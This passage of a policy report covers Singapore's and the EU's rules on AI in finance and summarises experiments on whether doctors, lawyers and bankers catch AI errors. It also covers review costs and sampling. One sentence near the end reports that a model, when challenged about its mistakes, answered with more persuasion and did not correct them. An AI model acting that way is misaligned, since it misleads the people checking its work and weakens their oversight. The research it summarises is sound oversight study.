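The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025 and finalized them on October 7, 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents. The guidelines are specific to AI, but they don't count as an AI-specific rule here because MAS guidelines are not legally binding. A firm that ignores them commits no offense, but MAS may consider this when assessing how risky the firm is.

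Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* summarizes the draft. A firm that builds AI into its business first has to find out where it uses AI and keep an inventory. It then assesses how much each use matters, based on the possible impact, the complexity of the technology and how heavily the firm relies on it. It does this twice, before and after accounting for its controls.

Suppose an insurer uses one AI system to summarize staff meetings and another to decide which medical claims to reject. The meeting tool needs little more than an entry in the inventory. The claims system scores high on impact and reliance. Requiring an employee to approve every rejection lowers the remaining risk, but only if the employee actually examines the claims.

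The higher the risk, the more the insurer should do over the system's life. The draft has 12 groups of controls, including data quality, fairness, human oversight, testing, independent review before launch, and monitoring afterward. Under another group, change management, the insurer would need a procedure for vendor updates and a plan for retiring the system. Much of this resembles the model risk management that banks have practiced since 2011, but MAS extends it to language models and to firms that never had a model risk department.

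The Asia Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (ASIFMA), a trade group, supported the general approach of MAS's draft guidelines but called their scope "overly broad." ASIFMA (2026) argued that complexity is a poor measure of risk, as the OCC later did in its framework for examiners. ASIFMA also wanted firms to be accountable only for AI they buy, not for AI their suppliers use. MAS apparently did not accept this. Under the final guidelines, firms are accountable for AI in the services they deliver even when a third party develops or operates it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). In one respect ASIFMA wanted a wider scope than the draft's, which exempted tools that summarize research. It thought that any tool able to produce material for clients should be covered.

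The inventory doesn't suit AI agents well. ASIFMA asked whether a firm with 50 agents in one system should make one entry or 50. Fifty entries would soon become unmanageable, but a single entry could hide the one agent that can send payments. Listing agents by their permissions would make more sense. ASIFMA also thought the draft still relied on assumptions from traditional machine learning.

MAS seems to accept that it has more to do on AI agents. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that MAS will ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance on agents would be useful. In July 2026, MAS published a white paper with banks and technology firms that proposes a framework for controlling agents as they work. Rahmat Lim (2026) describes it in *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance*.

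The guidelines do not cover AI agents that consumers choose to use themselves. AsiaOne's *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details* (2026) reports that in November MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, advised people not to give AI agents their financial account logins, because there were too few safeguards to keep the agents within their users' instructions. A bank may be unable to tell that software is using a customer's password, and the company that made the agent is often not a financial institution.

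MAS expects firms to meet the sections on oversight and risk management systems from October 2027, and those on life-cycle controls and staff capability by October 2028. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* calls these sections "requirements" that enter into force, which overstates how binding they are.

### Credit scoring under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the fully AI-specific alternative. It classes AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness as high-risk, unless its purpose is to detect fraud. The developer of a scoring system must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging and human oversight, and assess whether the system conforms to the act before selling it. The developer must also register the system in an EU database.

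A lender must also assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights before first using it. It must then assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it performs and tell applicants that it is using high-risk AI. If the lender rejects an applicant based on the score, the applicant can ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role. Fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Unlike the FCA, European regulators can act against the developer of a scoring system even if the developer has no financial license.

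These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. But the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay. EU lawmakers then moved the date for credit scoring and similar uses to December 2, 2027. Until then, lenders must still follow EU data protection law, which limits fully automated decisions about people, and consumer credit law, which requires them to assess whether borrowers can repay.

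### Speed, clarity and survival

| Regulator | Approach | Legal force | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC | Rule on firms' technology, proposed July 2023 | Would have been binding | Withdrawn June 2025 |
| FINRA | Notice of June 2024 on existing rules | The rules bind firms; the notice adds no duties | Rule 3110 covers firms' use of AI |
| FCA | General duties on firms and managers | Binding | No AI-specific rules; guidance planned |
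| MAS | AI guidelines, proposed November 2025 | Not legally binding | Issued; expectations apply from October 2027 |
| European Union | AI statute, proposed April 2021 | Binding | Credit-scoring duties postponed to December 2027 |

Existing duties clearly apply sooner than AI-specific ones. FINRA could examine a firm's chatbot under Rule 3110 on the day the firm switched it on. MAS took 11 months to turn its draft into final guidelines and gave firms another year before the first expectations apply. If the EU keeps to its new date, its first duties for credit scoring will apply more than six and a half years after the Commission's first proposal, which was written before ChatGPT existed.

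The AI-specific texts are clearer about what a firm should do. A small insurer can begin with MAS's inventory, while "reasonable steps" gives it little idea where to start. But dedicated texts can also be unclear. The SEC's definition would have left advisers unsure whether it covered spreadsheets, and EU lenders received detailed duties without the standards they needed to meet them. MAS avoided the SEC's problem by excluding tools that only follow predefined rules and by requiring little of firms for minor uses. Linklaters' *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions* judged MAS's draft less prescriptive than the EU's act but still expected many firms to need major changes to comply.

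General duties have survived better than AI-specific rules so far, partly because nobody had to pass them again for AI. Governments can still weaken them, however. The British government has been consulting since 2025 on how to reduce the burden of the Senior Managers Regime, and a weaker regime would reduce the FCA's ability to regulate firms' use of AI. MAS's guidelines have survived consultation, but no firm has yet had to meet them.

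On this evidence, a regulator that already imposes strong general duties does best to keep them and add a short AI-specific text that is easy to revise, as MAS has done. Binding rules take longer to pass, but they are justified where the general duties apply to nobody, as with a company that sells scoring software or a consumer's own AI agent. They may also suit precise controls such as order limits, which the market access rule imposes without mentioning AI.

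None of these regulators appears to have published data showing that its approach reduces harm from AI. The available surveys measure how many firms use AI and what consumers think of it. The cases against Schwab, Knight Capital and Abarca show that regulators can enforce general rules when software fails, but all three concern older technology, and none shows how many failures the rules prevented.

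Regulators could learn more from multinational banks. If a bank runs the same customer assistant in London and Singapore, the FCA and MAS could compare how often it gives wrong answers in each city, and how long the bank takes to correct them, before and after the Singapore expectations begin to apply in October 2027. The difference between the cities might be small even if the guidelines work, because a bank that improves its controls for Singapore may well improve them in London too. ASIFMA reports that many parent companies already develop AI centrally and keep a single global inventory.

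## Experiments on whether professionals catch AI errors

Most professional duties that regulators have applied to AI are based on the assumption that a competent reviewer will catch its mistakes. Regulators have published little on whether this is true, but researchers have tested it by giving people AI output with known errors.

In 2022 Ben Green examined 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what such policies ask. The policies can therefore legitimize flawed systems, because an agency can point to a human reviewer instead of proving that its system works. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses came mainly in making decisions,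 while people and AI did better together at creating content.

### Physicians who received wrong advice

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of automation bias. People may act on a system's wrong advice, or overlook a problem because the system failed to flag it. Most experiments test only the first form.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

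Physicians who received unaltered AI advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received partly wrong advice scored 73.3 percent, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The advice contained errors in only half of the second group's cases, so if that group did as well as the first on the other half, it scored about 28 points lower on the cases with errors.

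This is good evidence that a training course does not remove automation bias. It is weaker evidence about ordinary practice, because the sample was small and the AI was wrong half the time, an error rate few hospitals would accept. Every physician also had AI advice, so the trial couldn't test whether partly wrong advice is worse than none. An earlier simulation with 223 health professionals, described in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, made that comparison. Correct AI support made correct decisions much more likely, but incorrect support made the professionals less accurate than they were without AI.

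Experience helps professionals catch AI errors, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 percent. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also found less automation bias among radiology residents with more training, but it tested only 20 residents.

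### Results with more accurate AI

A trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) tested how well pathologists review a much better system. They diagnosed the same lung samples with and without AI, and the AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3 percent. The pathologist gave the same wrong answer in 93 of those 120, but had also been wrong without AI in 81 of the 93. The pathologist had been right without AI in only 12. In another 477 readings, pathologists were wrong without AI but right with it.

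The trial clearly supports using the AI, but its results on review are less reassuring. Of the 120 readings in which the AI was wrong, the pathologist had been right without AI in at most 39. These are the 12 that became wrong and the 27 in which the pathologist did not repeat the AI's answer. The pathologists therefore gave up at least three in ten of the correct diagnoses that the AI contradicted. In the other 81 readings, the pathologist had been wrong without AI and gave the AI's wrong answer with it, which suggests that samples that are hard for the AI are often hard for pathologists too. A regulator therefore can't assume that a reviewer's mistakes are independent of the AI's.

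*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology experiment, found automation bias in about 7 percent of cases. It did not find that time pressure made the bias more frequent, though there may have been too few instances to tell. Time pressure did seem to make the effect more severe.

Some studies find little sign that people trust AI too much. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the US Military Academy with the general public, and both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial in real clinics, a statistical classifier did little better than chance at telling whether physicians' notes came from consultations with or without the chatbot's help. This is evidence that the physicians did not copy the chatbot's reports wholesale, but the analysis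 did not test how they would have handled a report containing a serious mistake.

### Law students, bankers and auditors

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial, first circulated as a draft in 2025. Law students completed six assignments, some without AI, some with OpenAI's o1-preview model and some with Vincent AI, a research tool that draws on legal sources. The tools raised productivity by 50 to 130 percent in five of the six tasks. LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025) gives 127 participants for the draft, and Clio's *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?* gives 137 for the published version.

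The quality of the work improved in four of the six tasks, mostly in clarity, organization and professionalism. The evidence on accuracy was mixed. LawNext reports that the students' assignments contained 11 hallucinations when they used o1-preview and three when they used Vincent AI. The students missed these 14 errors, but the counts do not include any errors they caught. The students also had no license or client to lose, and both tools date from 2024. Schwarcz and colleagues disclose that the vendors supplied free access but no funding.

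*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment on discrimination rather than factual mistakes. The researchers recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. The bankers chose borrowers from 12 pairs of applicants, and the human resources professionals chose whom to hire. Some participants had no AI, some received advice from a model that ignored gender and nationality, and some received advice from a model that used both and strongly favored men. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had.

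A European Commission experiment compared how professionals used advice from a fair AI model and a discriminatory one. They followed both models equally often, and their oversight did not prevent the second from discriminating. The fair model reduced gender bias in their choices but not nationality bias, partly because people overrode its advice to suit their own preferences. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination.

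However, the participants may have had a reason to follow the discriminatory model. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen performed, and that model predicted performance more accurately (about 92 percent, compared with 85 percent). A loan officer with a profit target faces a similar conflict, so the experiment is fairly realistic about banks, but it does not prove that the participants failed to notice the bias.

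Experiments on auditing have tended to measure trust in AI rather than error detection. Wisconsin School of Business describes one in which financial managers decided how far to accept an auditor's valuation of a patent. Managers whose companies used AI came nearly 20 percent closer to the auditor's figure when an AI system, rather than a person, had produced it. Gies Business (2026) reports two experiments on whether auditors rely more on AI-supported advice after writing about their own professional strengths. Neither source shows whether people would notice if the AI's evidence were wrong.

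No published experiment appears to have had licensed engineers review AI-drafted plans containing planted errors. A licensing board could commission one using the design from *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), in which machine-learning researchers each had an hour to find the same inserted errors in the same AI-generated paper and code.

### Skill loss

Reviewers also need to keep the skills to do the work themselves. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 to help doctors spot polyps (growths in the bowel). The clinics used the AI on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare the doctors' unassisted work before and after they got used to the AI.

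In the three months before the doctors started using AI, they found at least one adenoma, a precancerous polyp, in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 percent of colonoscopies done without AI and 25.3 percent of those done with it. The difference between the rate with AI and the original rate was not statistically significant.

The fall may have had other causes. The patients differed between the two periods, and the clinics' workload rose from 795 colonoscopies to 1,382 after Poland suspended a screening program and freed up appointments. Busier doctors might find fewer adenomas even if they had never used AI. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent withdrawing the scope, which can greatly affect what they find. The study also included only 19 doctors, all experienced.

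Two other studies found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3 percent of patients before using AI and 27.2 percent after they stopped. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analyzed 4,712 patients at one center over three years and found no decline in unassisted detection either. Neither study is conclusive. The margin of error in the Norwegian trial would allow a fall from 28 to about 23 percent among the experienced doctors, nearly as large as the one in the Polish study.

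The evidence from other kinds of work also conflicts. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomized trials with 1,222 people, in which those who had used AI for tasks such as mathematics and reading did worse and gave up more readily once they lost it. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a trial with the opposite result. About 100 law students summarized an unfamiliar area of law, half of them with AI, and then all wrote memos applying that law to a client's problem without AI. Those who had used AI earlier wrote better memos. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* notes that the law professors who ran the trial still warned that skills may atrophy with long-term use, which a short experiment cannot measure.

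Skill loss is therefore plausible but unproven. It would matter most for duties that depend on the reviewer being able to do the work alone, such as North Carolina's guideline that engineers be able to reproduce AI output without AI. Clinics could measure it by switching the AI off on random days, as the Polish clinics did, and comparing results over several years.

### When review makes things worse

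Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, asked 50 physicians to diagnose difficult written cases with or without GPT-4. The two groups scored about the same, 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without, even though GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who did not have it. The comparison somewhat favors GPT-4, because someone had already examined the patients and recorded the relevant facts. But GPT-4 is also far weaker than the models of late 2026.

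In the combined experiments from 2024, people using AI tended to do better than either people or AI alone when people were better than AI at the task, but adding people tended to make the results worse when AI was better. Revising with AI can also make good human work worse. In the last stage of the Minnesota trial, all the students used AI to revise their memos, and some of the strongest drafts got worse.

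A reviewer can still catch errors without being a better diagnostician than the software. A nurse who would do worse on the written cases may notice that the record belongs to another patient. A regulator that requires review needs to know whether reviewers correct more outputs than they make worse. Walter (2023) proposed testing human oversight in this way and not relying on it if it fails to prevent harm. Green similarly wanted agencies to have evidence that oversight works before depending on it. Most of the duties in medicine, law and finance still lack such evidence for the particular tool and task.

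### The arithmetic of review

The value of review depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. In an illustrative case, an AI system produces 10,000 outputs. A careful reviewer spends five minutes on each and catches 70 percent of the errors, while a reviewer who skims spends 30 seconds on each and catches 20 percent.

| | 2% wrong, careful review | 0.2% wrong, careful review | 0.2% wrong, skimming |
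|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 200 | 20 | 20 |
| Hours of review | 833 | 833 | 83 |
| Errors caught | 140 | 14 | 4 |
| Errors missed | 60 | 6 | 16 |
| Hours per error caught | 6 | 60 | 21 |

When the AI improves tenfold, careful review takes just as long but catches a tenth as many errors, so finding each one takes about 60 hours instead of six. Skimming now looks quite sensible, because it saves 750 hours, lets through only ten more errors than careful review, and takes a third as much time per error caught.

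The reviewer's daily experience encourages it too. Someone who reads 96 outputs in an eight-hour day would see about two errors a day at the higher error rate. At the lower rate, they would see only about one a week, and approving every output unread would be right 99.8 percent of the time.

The assumption that careful reviewers catch 70 percent is also generous. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a trial in which 203 peer reviewers of a scientific paper found about a third of ten major errors. In another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine, and short training courses helped only modestly. People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching images for a target object missed 7 percent of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when one in 100 did.

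Attention may also fade over the day. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* analyzed 1,700 colonoscopies at a Montreal hospital. With AI, doctors found adenomas in 49.9 percent of their first three patients of the day but 39.9 percent of later ones. Without AI, the rate stayed around 40 percent all day. Repeated alerts may have worn the doctors out, although other differences between early and late patients could have contributed.

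Accounting Today's *Errors in Deloitte report underscore need for care with AI* cites a McKinsey survey of organizations that use generative AI. Only 27 percent of respondents said that employees review all AI output before it is used, and a similar share said that employees check a fifth of it or less.

Review can also introduce errors. Suppose a careful reviewer checks 10,000 outputs, corrects 70 percent of the errors, and wrongly changes one in every 200 correct outputs. If 2 percent of the outputs are wrong, the reviewer removes 140 errors and adds 49, which is still a large improvement. If 0.2 percent are wrong, the reviewer removes 14 and adds about 50, so the clients would have been better off without the review.

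Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out when checking is worth the time. Let *k* be the average time it takes to find an error that is there, *R* the time to repair it, and *c* the time it costs somebody later if it gets through. Checking pays only if the AI's error rate is above

*k* / (*c* − *R*).

If finding an error takes five minutes, repairing it takes ten, and missing it wastes ten hours, the threshold is about 0.85 percent. As the AI's error rate falls toward that threshold, a reviewer who follows the formula spends less time on each output, but errors still get through at a rate of 0.85 percent.

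If a missed error causes a loss of 100 hours instead of ten, the threshold falls to about 0.08 percent, and an AI system that is wrong 0.2 percent of the time then needs checking. The reviewer spends the time checking, but a client or patient usually suffers from the error, so a reviewer left alone will tend to set *c* too low. A professional duty can help because the threat of discipline makes the reviewer bear part of that loss.

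Trusting the AI too much has the same effect as setting *c* too low. In a small experiment, Lijo had one AI system check another's financial briefs against company filings. When the checker was given an error rate for the drafting system that was one-tenth of the true rate, it verified seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it was given the true rate. It also let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none. The experiment did not involve people, but it suggests that a firm should be careful about giving its reviewers a vendor's accuracy figures.

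### What improves detection

One remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's. In 2022 Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tried this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who had to give a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterward, whether the AI was right or wrong. The method therefore suits tasks in which wrongly accepting the AI's answer does more harm than wrongly rejecting it. It also loses most of the time the AI would have saved. Hospitals may still have a legal reason to use it, because mock jurors judged radiologists more favorably when they looked at a scan twice.

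It also helps when an AI system expresses uncertainty. In 2024 Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions using a simulated AI search engine. When its answers opened with phrases like "I'm not sure, but," participants agreed with them less and got more questions right. These warnings have to match the real risk of error, because reviewers will soon ignore a warning that appears on every output.

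Explanations are less dependable. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that giving reasons for the AI's answer does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong answers. It also reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify. Software vendors can therefore do more by making output easier to check, for example by linking each figure in a summary to its source page. Asking the AI to defend its answer is a poor substitute for checking it. When consultants in a Harvard study tried to expose a model's mistakes, it responded with more persuasion instead of corrections, according to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026).

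Firms can also plant test errors. Airport security services already do this by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags and telling screeners immediately whether they caught them. Suppose a firm adds 100 planted errors to the 10,000 outputs, 20 of which already contain real errors. A reviewer then meets about one error a day instead of one a week, which makes skimming less tempting. If the reviewers catch 70 of the planted errors and 14 real ones, the firm can estimate that there were about 20 real errors (14 ÷ 0.7) and that six got through. Utah could learn more from such a test than from how often physicians agree with its prescribing AI. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, and the firm must remove them all before the work goes out.

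A second AI system can check the first. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through several AI reviewers. The best reviewer found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, created by deleting something from a paper. The missing safety features in the engineering ethics case were also omissions, so a person with a list of what the plans must contain would still be useful. Litvak did not count false alarms, which take time to investigate. Adding more AI reviewers also brings diminishing returns, because similar models make similar mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine AI judges that was worth only about two independent votes.

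### When sampling is the better duty

Once errors are rare, reviewers can often do more good by carefully reading fewer outputs. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 outputs are high-risk, such as letters about large debts or doses for patients with kidney disease, and that they contain ten of the 20 errors. A reviewer reads all 1,000 and a random 500 of the rest. This takes 125 hours and catches about seven errors, or one every 17 hours. The reviewer misses three high-risk errors, as many as under full review, and nearly all of the ten low-risk ones.

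Some of the 708 hours saved can be used to have a second person read the high-risk outputs. If that person also catches 70 percent of the errors the first reader missed, only about one high-risk error gets through, and the review takes 208 hours in total. In practice, the second reader will miss some of the same errors as the first, so the gain will be smaller. Even so, a duty to read everything once could leave the most vulnerable clients worse protected than a duty to read the riskiest quarter or tenth of the work twice.

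This works only if the firm can tell beforehand which outputs are high-risk. The random checks test that judgment, because a serious error among supposedly safe outputs shows that the sorting is wrong. They would also reveal if a software update had raised the error rate among ordinary outputs to 5 percent. The 500 random checks would then contain about 25 errors, and a careful reviewer would catch 17 or 18 of them.

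A duty to check only a sample of AI outputs is suitable when the outputs are frequent and similar and their errors are rare, modest and correctable, as with routine payment reminders. It is a poor duty when a single error can do irreversible harm and a reviewer can realistically catch it. Sampling is unnecessary when checking everything takes little effort, as when confirming that every case cited in a brief exists.

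A firm should also have to show that its AI's error rate is low before it can check only a sample of outputs. Lijo calculates that 352 checked outputs with no errors are enough to be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 0.85 percent. This assumes that the checker catches every error. If the checker catches only 70 percent, the firm needs about 500 checks that find no errors, which would take 42 hours at five minutes each. The firm should repeat these checks whenever the vendor changes the model.
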